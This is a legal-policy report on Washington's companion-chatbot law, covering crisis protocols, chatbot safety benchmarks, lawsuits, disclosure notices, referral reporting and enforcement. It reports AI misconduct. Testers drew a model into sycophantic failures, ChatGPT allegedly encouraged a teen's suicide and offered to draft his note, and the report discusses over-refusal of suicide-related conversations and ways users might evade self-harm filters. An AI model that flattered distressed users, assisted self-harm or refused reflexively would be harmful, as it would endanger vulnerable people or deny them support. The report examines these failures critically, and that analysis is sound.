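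Clinicians had a larger part in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), writing the user's side of 718 conversations and revising a separate list of scoring criteria for each. Of the 25 models tested, the median met 94.5% of the weighted criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation down. Models scored 74.2% overall on single messages and 68.5% on conversations of several turns, nearly all of which had just three user messages. Testers who tried to make one Gemini model fail over roughly 40 exchanges succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, most often by getting it to flatter or agree with them.

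K-Bench reports more encouraging results. Its leading models scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk, and average overall scores were nearly the same for imminent danger (96.4) as for low-severity cases (96.8). The scoring explains some of the difference from Liao and colleagues' results, because K-Bench averages many aspects of a conversation, whereas good replies do not reduce a count of harmful ones. K-Bench also tested models under its own prompts, not finished companion apps.

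### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August, the day OpenAI published its post about long conversations. The suit claims wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

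Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling them. They also allege that OpenAI automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies causing his death and said in its court response that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

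No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and Washington's act doesn't apply to events in California in 2025. Both sides' accounts could be accurate, as with the Gavalas suit against Google. Even 100 referrals wouldn't show that the safeguards on replies were reasonable.

NPR reports that ChatGPT offered to help write Adam's suicide note. A court applying Washington's wording would have good reason to call that offer "encouraging" because it treats the death as settled and helps with the preparations, even though it contains no instructions and doesn't urge anyone to act.

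The suit was still pending in September 2026. In January, a San Francisco judge had coordinated it with other claims against OpenAI, 13 in all, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen claims by July, that lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August the court approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes eight more suits that state attorneys general, not including Washington's, brought in October.

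### Whether the duty encourages refusal

Apart from any free-speech problem, critics can object that the duty will make chatbots worse at helping. An operator that shuts down every conversation about suicide and shows a hotline number will almost never produce a forbidden reply, and the act has no penalty for refusing too much. Fisher Phillips's advice to filter such conversations out suggests that some companies will do this. These refusals would hurt people who have told a chatbot something they haven't told anyone else. Rein and colleagues cite research finding that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help.

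The two changes to the first draft are a partial answer, since they leave operators room for ordinary discussion and for occasional mistakes.

The 2026 tests also suggest that a chatbot can be both safe and supportive. K-Bench's leading models scored well on both risk and supportive conversation. In DistressBench, the median model met 98.2% of the criteria for not moralising, so preachy replies are no longer the usual fault of general assistants. They more often leave out useful help, and in 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step toward help that the clinicians had specified.

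This answer is weaker for a small companion app, because a blunt filter costs much less than a model that handles these conversations well. None of the tests measured how companies respond to legal pressure.

In February 2026, the Reason Foundation proposed a legal defence to reduce overcautious compliance. It would have protected operators that disclose that the chatbot is AI, keep it from claiming to be human and refer suicidal users to crisis services. The legislature didn't adopt it. The defence required no safeguards on what the chatbot says about self-harm, so a company could have invoked it after its chatbot explained to a user how to die, as long as it had also shown the hotline number.

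## Notices for people who seek mental-health or medical advice

HB 2225 does not require operators to warn people who ask a chatbot for mental-health or medical advice. The law is often described as requiring this because committee drafts included such a duty for a few weeks in early 2026. Under the enacted law, people who ask for this advice get the same notice as other users, which states that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human.

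### How the health-advice notice came and went

The original bill, which the Washington State Legislature received in December 2025, contained nothing about health advice. In January, Representative Thomas proposed a substitute to the House committee that included the notice. Pincus, who had read a summary of the substitute, told the committee on 22 January that the notice was one of the changes he especially appreciated. The committee approved the substitute the next day.

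If a person was "seeking mental or other medical advice", the committee text published by the Washington State Legislature required the operator to disclose clearly and conspicuously that the chatbot "is not a health care professional" and that people should not use it for such advice.

The House draft put this notice on the same timetable as the not-human notice: at the beginning of the interaction, at least every three hours, and at each new session. But nobody has asked for advice when an interaction begins, so an operator could have shown the health warning to everyone at the outset to be safe, or waited for a medical question and counted three hours from there. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026), which a Senate committee approved a week after the House committee acted, fixed this by applying the timetable only to the not-human notice. The operator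 would still have had to warn a person who sought advice, but not on a schedule.

The Senate dropped the health-advice notice before the House did. On 12 February it adopted a striking amendment from Wellman, according to FastDemocracy, and the bill it passed that day doesn't include the notice, according to the text published by the Washington State Legislature. The House bill, which Callan's amendment rewrote five days later, doesn't include it either, according to the legislature's text. The Senate's changes in March didn't restore it.

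The bill texts include no reason for the removal. An official explanation would most likely be in the amendment summaries and staff bill reports, which BillTrack50's *WA HB2225* lists. The same two amendments also replaced the definition of a companion chatbot with one close to California's, turned some absolute duties into duties to take reasonable measures, and stopped requiring the not-human notice at every new session. California's companion-chatbot law has no health-advice notice. Legislators may have dropped the notice incidentally while moving the bill toward California's model, or cut it to reduce the burden on operators, and neither would mean that they thought it harmful.

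Whatever their reason, legislators removed the sentence that imposed this duty before they passed the bill, which makes it hard to argue that the act's general wording still imposes it.

The mistaken description probably began as accurate reporting. Government Technology's *Washington May Push AI Companies to Add Mental Health Safeguards*, a republished Seattle Times story, reported that an operator would have to disclose that the AI "is not a health care provider" to anyone seeking mental or physical health advice. That was true of both bills at the time, after the committees had approved them but before either chamber had voted. Anyone who later summarised the law from that story or the committee drafts would have included a requirement that had since been removed. BillTrack50's summary of the final bill correctly leaves it out.

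### The not-human notice

The Washington State Legislature requires operators to give every user a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is not human. Operators must show it at the start and then at least every three hours, or every hour for known minors and on chatbots directed to minors.

An adult who opens the app at 7 p.m. and chats until 11:30 should see at least two notices, one at 7 and another by 10. A 15-year-old whose age the operator knows should see at least five in the same session. If the operator doesn't know the teenager's age and the chatbot isn't directed to minors, the teenager gets the adult schedule.

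Both committee drafts defined "knows" to include any age the operator had attributed to a user for marketing, but the act does not define the word. If an operator's advertising system has labelled someone as 15 but the account form gives an age of 19, the operator can more easily deny knowing that the user is a minor than it could have under the drafts. The act does not define "directed to minors" either, and Gluck notes that it authorises no agency to do so. She expects some operators to avoid the problem by showing the notice hourly to everyone.

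California and Oregon require the notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, as Washington's bill did when filed. CCIA complained that this standard created legal ambiguity. The legislature removed the ambiguity by requiring the notice in every case, which makes the duty easy to follow. Even the Reason Foundation, which found much of the bill vague, cited the not-human disclosure as an example of a concrete requirement.

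The act doesn't say how long a pause must be to end an interaction, a gap that Gluck also finds in California's law. If someone opens the app for five minutes ten times a day, the operator might have to show ten notices or only a few. Earlier drafts required a notice at each new session, but legislators deleted that line. An operator could argue that they wanted fewer notices, and a plaintiff could answer that the line was redundant because each session is a new interaction. Operators can avoid this dispute with little effort by showing the notice every time the app opens.

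It is also unclear whether a permanent label at the top of the screen would comply. The label is visible at the start and in every hour after that, but the act calls for a "notification" at intervals, which sounds more like a new message each time. In a voice conversation, the user can't see a label on a locked phone, so the chatbot should speak the notice aloud.

Operators must keep the chatbot from claiming to be human and take reasonable measures to prevent any other output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. For example, a companion character that complains of back pain after a long drive hasn't explicitly claimed to be human, but the remark conflicts with the notice. Companion apps will have trouble complying, because such remarks are part of a character's appeal. A user might even ask the character to pretend to be a person. The act has no exception for role-play, although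 a court might be lenient if both sides clearly understood that they were pretending.

Pincus wanted legislators to go further. He called chatbots' use of "I" and "me" the most powerful manipulative technique in these products, and said a notice every three hours could not counter it when chatbots speak that way constantly. The legislature did not restrict chatbots' use of the first person. It also did not require reminders to take a break, which California and Oregon both require for minors.

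### A question about stopping an antidepressant

Suppose Priya, who is 34, has taken an antidepressant for a year and feels well. She asks her companion app whether she can stop tonight. Stopping some antidepressants abruptly can cause dizziness, anxiety and poor sleep, and the depression may return. Doctors therefore usually lower the dose gradually.

| What happens | House committee draft | Enacted law |
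|---|---|---|
| Priya opens the app | Not-human notice, and arguably the health-advice notice too | Not-human notice |
| She asks whether she can stop tonight | Health-advice notice | No further notice |
| The chatbot answers her question | No rule on whether the advice is sound | No rule on whether the advice is sound |
| She is still chatting three hours later | Both notices again | Not-human notice again |
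| She asks if she is talking to a real doctor | Operator must prevent a claim to be human | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent a claim to be human |
| She writes that she wants to die | Crisis referral | Crisis referral |

Neither text regulates the answer to Priya's question, which is what matters most to her. Under the draft, a chatbot could have told her to throw the pills away as long as it showed the notice. A good answer would tell her not to stop suddenly and to ask the prescriber or a pharmacist how to taper, none of which is in the notice. The notice would also have seemed odd next to a good answer, because it would have told her not to use the chatbot for the advice it had just given.

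The crisis protocol won't help her unless she expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The same is true of people with other serious symptoms. The Seattle Times story cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Someone in a manic episode who talks about buying three cars but doesn't mention suicide or self-harm would get only the not-human notice from a covered chatbot in Washington.

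### Whether Washington lost much

The argument for the notice is that people can know they are talking to software and still trust it too much. Priya can learn from the not-human notice that no person is typing, but not that the software has no medical training or licence, or that nobody qualified has checked its answer. She may even take "artificially generated" as a recommendation if she thinks computers are more accurate than doctors. A companion app adds to the problem because it remembers her, seems to care about her and gives medical answers in the same confident tone as everything else.

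While promoting a different bill, Representative Edwin Obras argued that people who turn to chatbots for medical advice need to understand both what they are talking to and the limits of its abilities, according to Washington State House Democrats' *House passes Obras’ bill protecting nursing titles from AI technology* (2026). HB 2225 requires operators to tell users what they are talking to, but not to explain those limits.

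The main practical objection is that the trigger was vague. "I have a headache" might be a request for advice or just a complaint. The Nexus of Privacy, writing about Washington's health-privacy law, gives an example that also applies here, of a user who asks, "how do I know whether I'm depressed?" That user could be asking for a diagnosis or starting a conversation about a bad month. Much of the conversation on a companion app is about loneliness, sleep, grief and worry, and a cautious operator would treat most of it as seeking mental-health advice.

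Showing notices often, which supporters could defend as harmless, works better for a hotline number than for a warning. A hotline number is useful to the few who need it and easy for the rest to skip, but people stop reading warnings that appear all the time. To show notices more selectively, an operator would need another classifier. It would have the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as the one for suicide risk, but for a much less clearly defined category.

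A further objection is that the notice could have turned away people who have nobody else to ask. Suppose a man with no insurance finally tells a chatbot that he can't stop checking the locks, then sees a banner saying that he should not use it for mental-health advice. He may close the app, and he still has no therapist. The draft didn't require the operator to tell him where else he could go.

Dropping the notice probably did little harm to Washington's users. The draft's warning was too general to help with a particular question and would have appeared too often for users to keep noticing it. But the concern behind it was sound, and operators can still address it voluntarily. When a chatbot answers a question about medication, they can have it say within the answer that it isn't a clinician and tell the user which part to check and with whom.

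### Evidence on medical disclaimers

By 2025 chatbots had almost stopped giving such warnings unprompted. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to language models released from 2022 onward and searched the answers for disclaimer phrases. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to 0.97% for the 2025 models. They also tested models that can interpret images on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The share for those models fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

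This finding weakens one argument against the notice, that companies would warn people anyway. It doesn't show that people became less safe, because the study counted disclaimers without measuring how readers responded to them. A model can also drop the stock disclaimer while giving better advice, including advice to see a doctor. The researchers tested models with single questions and images, not companion apps that a user has been chatting with for weeks. The newest models in the study are now more than a year old, so 0.97% is a poor estimate of the disclaimer rate for the chatbots people will use when the act takes effect.

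Legislators would have needed a randomized trial, rather than a count of disclaimers, to judge the draft's notice. Researchers would have shown the warning to a random subset of people who asked for medical advice, then checked whether people in each group consulted a professional or followed bad advice.

### Evidence on reminders that a chatbot is not human

The legislature kept the not-human notice on the assumption that it protects people, and said in its findings that it was particularly concerned that minors may lose track of the difference between human and machine. The notice plainly helps users whom a chatbot would otherwise deceive. But most people who open a companion app have chosen to talk to an AI, and it is less obvious what a reminder does for them.

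People can become attached to a program even when they know it is a program. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human can do harm. Many users confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person and won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder tells them nothing new. It may also make isolated users feel more alone when they are asking for support, by reminding them that the only listener they have isn't a person.

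This argument about likely effects doesn't come from an experiment on reminders, but there is related experimental evidence. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that people felt more heard after reading replies written by an AI than by humans. They felt less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI, so a label can take away some of the comfort.

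Whether this loss of comfort is bad depends on the user. It may be what the legislature wanted for a teenager who has begun to prefer a companion character to friends, but it has no obvious benefit for a widower who talks to one for ten minutes before bed. The experiment also compared beliefs about who had written a reply. It didn't test repeated reminders on people who already knew they were talking to a chatbot, and those reminders may only annoy them.

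The worst time for a reminder is just after a disclosure. Suppose a 16-year-old writes at 9.59 p.m. that she has started cutting herself again, and the hourly notice is due at 10. If the app interrupts with "You are talking to an AI, not a human", she may read it as a reply. The act requires the notice at least every hour, so the operator may show it early, at 9.40, while the conversation is about homework. The operator could also combine the notice and the crisis referral in one message that explains why a person could help in ways the chatbot can't. But it can't skip the notice, since the act has no exception for a user in crisis.

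Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument is a good reason to time and word the notice carefully, but a weaker reason to abolish it, because operators can reduce the harm and some users, especially young ones, might be fooled without any notice.

### States that restrict chatbots posing as professionals

Other states have focused more on what a chatbot or its maker claims than on what the user seeks. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists professional licensure as one of the six core kinds of requirement in chatbot bills. According to Tobey and colleagues, several of the twelve companion-chatbot laws forbid operators to let their products pose as mental-health professionals or claim to provide licensed care.

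Colorado's law covers more professions, including health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. While the bill was still in the legislature, Kiowa County Press' *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots* described it as a ban on "acting as" a medical or behavioral health provider. Tobey and colleagues describe the enacted law as restricting representations, which is narrower. A chatbot that explains how antidepressants work may be doing something doctors do without representing that it is a doctor.

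California addressed this in AB 489, a statute separate from its companion-chatbot law. AB 489 forbids AI developers and deployers to use terms or phrases that falsely imply that the AI has a health care licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. It covers the product's output as well as its advertising. An app could not call a character "Dr. Rowan, psychiatrist" and rely on a disclaimer in small print.

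Three laws from 2025 deal specifically with mental health:

- Nevada forbids companies to represent that an AI system can provide professional mental or behavioral health care.
- Illinois goes further and bars companies from providing therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, though therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. A disclaimer would not make an AI therapist lawful there.
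- Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and not human before the user gains access, again if the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks.

Utah's disclosure serves much the same purpose as Washington's not-human notice but has to be repeated far less often. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight of these more specialised laws, the later ones in Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. They also single out Connecticut, which, with narrow exceptions, forbids offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot could offer mental-health services. That rule would be severe for a general assistant because almost any capable model will try to counsel an unhappy teenager.

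A ban on false credentials avoids most of the problems with Washington's dropped notice. An operator doesn't have to guess whether a user is seeking advice, because the ban applies to what the chatbot says about itself. It also doesn't require a warning that users will learn to ignore or that turns away people who need help. But the ban doesn't help Priya if her chatbot gives bad advice without claiming to be a doctor. Illinois's law might not help her either, because her question is about medication, not therapy.

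Washington's act unintentionally includes part of a ban on chatbots posing as health professionals. Only people hold professional licences, so a chatbot that says "I'm a licensed psychologist in Tacoma" is in effect claiming to be human, which the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent. The rule doesn't cover a chatbot that says "I'm an AI therapist and I can treat your depression", because that statement is consistent with the notice that the chatbot is an AI. A plaintiff would have to challenge the statement as deceptive under general consumer law.

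Obras's bill, HB 2155, would prohibit AI tools from using nursing titles or credentials. The House passed it on 11 February, six days before passing HB 2225 without the health-advice notice. HB 2155 covers only nursing titles and credentials, so a chatbot that called itself a therapist would not violate it.

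## Publishing the protocol and the number of referrals

HB 2225 requires operators to publish on their websites and in their apps the details of their crisis protocol and the number of crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year.

The published details should cover the measures against harmful replies as well as detection and referral, because the Washington State Legislature asked for the details of "the protocols required by this section", which include those measures. An operator that described its hotline banner but not how it keeps the chatbot from giving self-harm instructions would meet only part of the requirement.

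The act doesn't specify how much detail the published protocol must include, but a line like "We use advanced AI to keep you safe" surely isn't enough. A parent would want to know whether the system checks single messages or whole conversations, what their child would see after an alert, and whether an employee might read the chat. An operator can answer these questions in a page of plain English.

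The act also sets no date for updating the count. Read literally, it requires an operator to publish its 2027 total on 1 January 2028, but a court would presumably allow some time to compile it.

### From the attorney general to the website

As introduced in the Washington State Legislature, the bill required operators to publish the number of referrals on their websites. The House committee's January text, published by the Legislature, kept the protocol public but would have required operators to send the number each year to the attorney general, who had no duty to publish it. The enacted version put the number back on the website, added it to the app, and dropped the report to the attorney general, so operators don't have to report to any agency.

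The attorney general would have had every figure in one place and could have noticed if a company sent none. Now anyone can read a company's figure, but they have to look for it, and the act creates no register of operators. A researcher who wanted a statewide total would have to find every companion app available in Washington and check each one. Public posting is more useful than reports to the attorney general for a parent choosing between two apps, but less useful for anyone studying the industry. The legislature could have required companies to do both.

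### Reports in California and Oregon

California requires operators to publish the protocol on their own websites and, from 1 July 2027, to report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. The report covers only the number of referral notifications in the preceding calendar year, the protocols for dealing with users' suicidal ideation, and the protocols that keep the chatbot from responding in prohibited ways. The office then posts data from the reports, so BakerHostetler is slightly wrong to list California among the states where operators publish the number of referrals themselves.

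The first draft of Oregon's bill also had operators report to a state agency, the Oregon Health Authority, which could have set the form and contents of the reports by rule and would have published a summary. A legislative amendment replaced the authority with "a publicly accessible website". That made the reports easier to see, but it also removed the only body that could have made operators count referrals the same way.

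| | Washington | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the protocol appears | Website and app | Website | Website, and again in the annual report |
| Who publishes the count | Operator | Office of Suicide Prevention | Operator |
| When the count is due | No date given | Annually from 1 July 2027 | By 31 December each year |
| Express ban on personal information | No | Yes | Yes |

Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* correctly groups Washington with Oregon as states that require public posting instead of reports to an agency. Gluck writes that Washington has no reporting requirement comparable to the other two. That is fair in that Washington requires no separate annual report, but its operators still have to publish the same kind of number.

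Oregon's figures may be old when published, because each report covers the previous calendar year and an operator could wait until the last day of 2028 to publish its referrals for 2027. Washington doesn't ban including personal information, but this matters less than it seems because a yearly total doesn't identify anyone.

### What counts as one referral

The act doesn't define "crisis referral notifications issued to users", and two honest companies could count them very differently.

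Operators might not all count the same users. The act defines an operator by its "users in this state", but its definition of a user mentions no place. Read literally, the count covers everyone who uses the chatbot for personal purposes, wherever they are. Washington would have little reason to want a count of referrals made in other countries, so a court might well limit the count to Washington. Some companies will prefer a single worldwide figure because it saves them from working out where people are. If they post that figure for every state, anyone who adds up the states' totals will count the same referrals several times. An operator can avoid this by publishing a Washington figure and a worldwide figure, each labelled.

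Repeat messages are easier to count, because the act requires operators to report the number of notifications. If Dana's app shows her the 988 box six times in one night, the operator should report six, even if she had only one crisis.

It is less clear whether a hotline number inside an ordinary reply counts as a referral notification. The protocol clause uses the word "responses" for messages that refer users to help, while the disclosure clause uses "notifications". The better reading is that any message making the referral counts. If only banners and pop-ups counted, as a company could argue, an operator whose chatbot makes every referral in its own words could report zero.

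The operator still has to find the referral messages. Searching replies for "988" would miss a referral that gave only a text line, and would wrongly count an answer to a student who asked when 988 began. The operator also needs a rule for whether a banner and a reply that appear together count as one referral or two. A start-up that rents its chatbot from another company may not have the records. In its advice on California's law, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims tells such businesses to revisit their vendor contracts so that they can monitor and report interactions.

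Another gap, which BakerHostetler noticed in April, is that the act doesn't say whether the count includes referrals made before it takes effect. If those referrals count, operators must publish a figure for 2026 in January 2027. California and Oregon limit their counts to referrals made under their own laws. Washington's wording has no such limit, which favours including 2026. An operator could argue that the figure is one of the details of a protocol "required by this section", and that the section required nothing in 2026.

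The argument matters little for a company that also operates in California, where the first report will cover 2026 anyway. A company that kept no records should say so and give the date it started counting, rather than present an estimate as a count.

Nobody has to check these numbers, and Washington prescribes no format for them. California's Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), will require operators that admit children to hire an independent auditor by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor examines compliance with the children's law, including how the operator tested its safeguards. The requirement to report referrals is in a separate chapter of California's code, so the audit need not cover the count.

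### Two operators, 1,000 and 12,000 referrals

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have 1,000 users at risk during the year. Alder reports 1,000 referrals and Birch reports 12,000. The table gives two invented explanations for these figures.

| | At-risk users referred | Referrals to them | Referrals to other users | Published total | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, first version | 900 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
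| Birch, first version | 600 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 400 |
| Alder, second version | 225 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 775 |
| Birch, second version | 950 | 11,400 | 600 | 12,000 | 50 |

In the first version, Alder finds 900 of the 1,000 people and counts each person once, however many messages they receive. Birch finds 600 but counts every message, an average of 15 per person, and its detector also sends 3,000 referrals to people who were never at risk. Birch's total number of referrals is therefore twelve times Alder's, even though Birch missed four times as many people.

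In the second version, both companies count every message. Alder's detector is poor and finds only 225 people, who get four referrals each. Birch finds 950 people and refers each of them twelve times on average. Birch is now much better at detection than Alder, but both published totals are unchanged.

The figures do not support the conclusion that Birch is more vigilant or that its users are in more danger, though the totals alone might suggest either. Even the last column, which no operator could fill in exactly, does not record whether anyone called the hotline or what the chatbot wrote afterwards.

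A company can also change its referral total without protecting anyone. It could lower the detector's threshold to look attentive, or show fewer repeat banners to avoid a headline about 12,000 suicide warnings. A fall from one year to the next might mean that fewer users were in crisis, that an update broke the detector, or that someone changed the counting rule.

The number of referrals is still useful for spotting extreme cases, though not for ranking the operators in between. If a companion app with a million weekly users reports three referrals for the year, either its detection or its counting is almost certainly broken. A sudden change in one company's number should also prompt questions, provided the company has kept the same definition.

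### Figures that would help more

The easiest improvement would be to publish the number of different people who received a referral, along with the total number of users and conversations. If Alder has 100,000 users and Birch has 3 million, Alder issued 10 referrals per thousand users and Birch issued 4, even though Birch issued more in total. The number of people referred would show how many of Birch's referrals went to people who had already received one.

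False alarms take more work to measure. An operator could have trained reviewers read a random sample of flagged conversations, then publish the sample size and the share in which they saw a real sign of risk. As the earlier calculation showed, that share can be low even for a very accurate detector, so the operator should explain the figure. To estimate how many people the detector misses, the operator would need test conversations that clinicians had already assessed for risk. Colorado's August draft asked for a similar figure, the share of referrals that reached users really at risk.

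An earlier draft of California's law would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation came up, "whether expressed by the user or prompted by the chatbot", according to *SB 243*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Operators would also have had to undergo regular outside audits and publish a summary. The enacted law contains neither requirement. The figure for ideation prompted by the chatbot was the more serious loss because it would have described the chatbot's own output, while a referral count mostly reflects how users behave and how sensitive the detector is.

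The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses a later bill that would stop a chatbot from replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human had reviewed the case. Operators would report on these pauses every year. Pauses are easier to define than referrals because each one has a start and a documented human decision. But better statistics are a poor reason to cut off a distressed user who is waiting for a reviewer, and an operator could record human reviews without stopping the chatbot's replies.

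### Protocols already on company websites

California's rule on publishing protocols has applied since January 2026, so some companies have already posted theirs. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) covers the chatbot Pi. When Pi detects content about suicide or self-harm, it acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and links to local services through ThroughLine's directory. It may also pause the conversation so the user takes a break. The company says it tests its models on custom safety benchmarks, shows Pi examples of good crisis replies and checks user feedback for systemic problems.

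That is enough for a user to know roughly what will happen, and for a critic to question whether a pause is wise. But the page omits how detection works, what triggers a pause, how long one lasts and whether an employee ever reads a conversation. It has no test results, error rates or referral numbers. Inflection AI would need to add the yearly referral count and cover eating disorders, which the page also omits, before relying on it in Washington.

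MatchWell's *Safety Protocols* is shorter. When the company, which calls its chatbots Digital Twins, detects signs of self-harm, it blocks the reply, refers the user to 988 and the Crisis Text Line, and advises contacting emergency services in immediate danger. It promises to send California its referral counts from July 2027. The company says little about its safeguards on replies beyond mentioning "filters to prevent harmful or explicit responses". A plaintiff in Washington could fairly say that this names a safeguard without giving its details.

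The two pages give little detail, but they show a difference in design. Pi responds to the user's distress, though it may then pause, while MatchWell withholds the chatbot's reply. Someone who dreads being cut off could choose between them on that basis. Neither page shows which detector works better, and Anthropic's longer protocol, described earlier, gives no accuracy figure either. Washington's act probably won't change this, because it requires companies to disclose their safeguards but not how well they work.

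### Whether publication helps people evade the safeguards

Companies have a practical reason to keep these disclosures vague, whether or not the First Amendment lets a state compel them. Users who want instructions for self-harm might learn from the details which phrasing the filters miss, and teenagers who don't want a parent to find out might learn which words trigger an alert.

The worry is justified for some details. An operator shouldn't publish its list of flagged phrases, the exact score at which its classifier raises an alert, or prompts that recently defeated its safeguards. But the worry is weak for most other details. Knowing that a classifier checks the whole conversation, for example, gives someone very little help in fooling it. People who want to get around a filter can keep rewording the request until something works, and a person who wants to hide suicidal thoughts can do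 so without inside knowledge by not mentioning them.

Adam's Law, in GovBuddy's text, addresses the problem by requiring only a "high-level description" of how a chatbot protects children and by keeping full audit reports confidential once the attorney general has them. Washington's act requires operators to publish "the details" and has no exception for security or trade secrets. An operator that withholds its phrase list would have to argue that "the details" has a reasonable limit. It should win, since publishing the list would weaken the detection that the same section requires.

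Whether to publish error rates is harder to decide. If an operator announced that its detector misses half of all suicidal messages in Vietnamese, a few people might exploit the gap. But Vietnamese-speaking families would know not to rely on the detector, and the operator would face pressure to fix it. If the repair takes weeks rather than years, an operator could reasonably fix a gap that bad before publishing it, as software companies do with security flaws.

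## Enforcement under the Consumer Protection Act

No Washington agency licenses AI companion chatbots or inspects their crisis protocols. An operator that posts a protocol but never uses it faces no consequences until someone takes action under the state's Consumer Protection Act (CPA), a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The attorney general can seek penalties without showing that anyone lost money, but a private person must show a financial loss, and a user's death does not count as one under the CPA.

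### How a breach becomes an unfair practice

Under section 6 of HB 2225, any violation is an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce. Someone who proves that an operator broke the law therefore doesn't have to argue separately that the violation was unfair or deceptive.

Section 6 also closes off a defence by stating that a violation "is not reasonable in relation to the development and preservation of business". *Basic Principles of Trade Regulation Law Applicable to CPA Cases* quotes a clause of the CPA that protects practices that are reasonable in this sense. Without section 6, a start-up might have argued that launching in January and adding crisis detection in June was a reasonable way to build a company.

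An operator that omits the three-hour notice and one that has no crisis protocol both commit an unfair practice, though a judge would presumably penalise them very differently.

### What the attorney general can do

*RCW 19.86.080 Attorney general may restrain prohibited acts* lets the attorney general sue in the state's name or on behalf of its residents. A court can order the operator to stop the violation and return money it gained from it. The court can also award legal costs to whichever side wins, so the state may have to pay the operator's costs if it loses.

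The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.86 RCW* lets the attorney general demand documents, written answers and oral testimony before suing. This power may matter more for HB 2225 than for most consumer laws, because the best evidence about a crisis protocol (test results, alert thresholds, complaints about harmful replies) is in the company's own files.

*RCW 19.86.140 Civil penalties* sets a maximum civil penalty of $7,500 per violation. An extra $5,000 applies when an unlawful practice targets or affects people based on characteristics such as age or mental disability. Violating an injunction carries a penalty of up to $125,000. A companion app for teenagers that had no crisis-response protocol could plausibly face the extra $5,000 because of its users' age. The extra penalty would be harder to justify for an app used by suicidal adults, since suicidal thoughts are not in themselves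 a disability.

HB 2225 doesn't say how to count violations. If an operator with 50,000 Washington subscribers has no crisis-response protocol, a court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $7,500, or one per subscriber, with a maximum of $375 million. The judge can set any amount below the maximum, so the higher figure is mostly useful to the state in settlement talks. Penalties go to the state, so users get money from the attorney general's case only if the court orders refunds.

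### What a private plaintiff must prove

In *Hangman Ridge Stables v. Safeco Title Insurance* (1986), the Washington Supreme Court set out five elements of a private CPA claim. Under section 6, a plaintiff who proves a breach also establishes three of them.

| Element | After a proven breach of HB 2225 |
|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive act or practice | Section 6 settles it |
| In trade or commerce | Section 6 settles it |
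| An effect on the public interest | Section 6 settles it |
| Injury to the plaintiff's business or property | Plaintiff must prove it |
| Causation | Plaintiff must prove it |

Under RCW 19.86.093, a plaintiff can establish harm to the public interest by showing that the defendant violated a statute that incorporates the Consumer Protection Act.

Individuals can sue under HB 2225 because it does not limit enforcement to the attorney general. Washington's law on biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, contains the same declaration as section 6, but the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.375.030 Application of consumer protection act* adds that only the attorney general may enforce that law.

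The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.090 Civil action for damages* allows a successful plaintiff to get an injunction, actual damages, and costs, including a reasonable attorney's fee. The judge may also raise the damages to as much as three times the actual loss, within a limit of $25,000.

### Why personal injury and grief don't count

The Act's "business or property" requirement excludes most of what a suicidal user or a bereaved parent suffers. In *Montes v. SPARC Group*, Gordon McCloud (2026), writing for the state supreme court, restated the rule that only economic losses count, not personal injury, mental distress, embarrassment or inconvenience. But even a minimal expense is enough, and the plaintiff need not put an exact figure on it, according to a Court of Appeals opinion published by Washington Courts.

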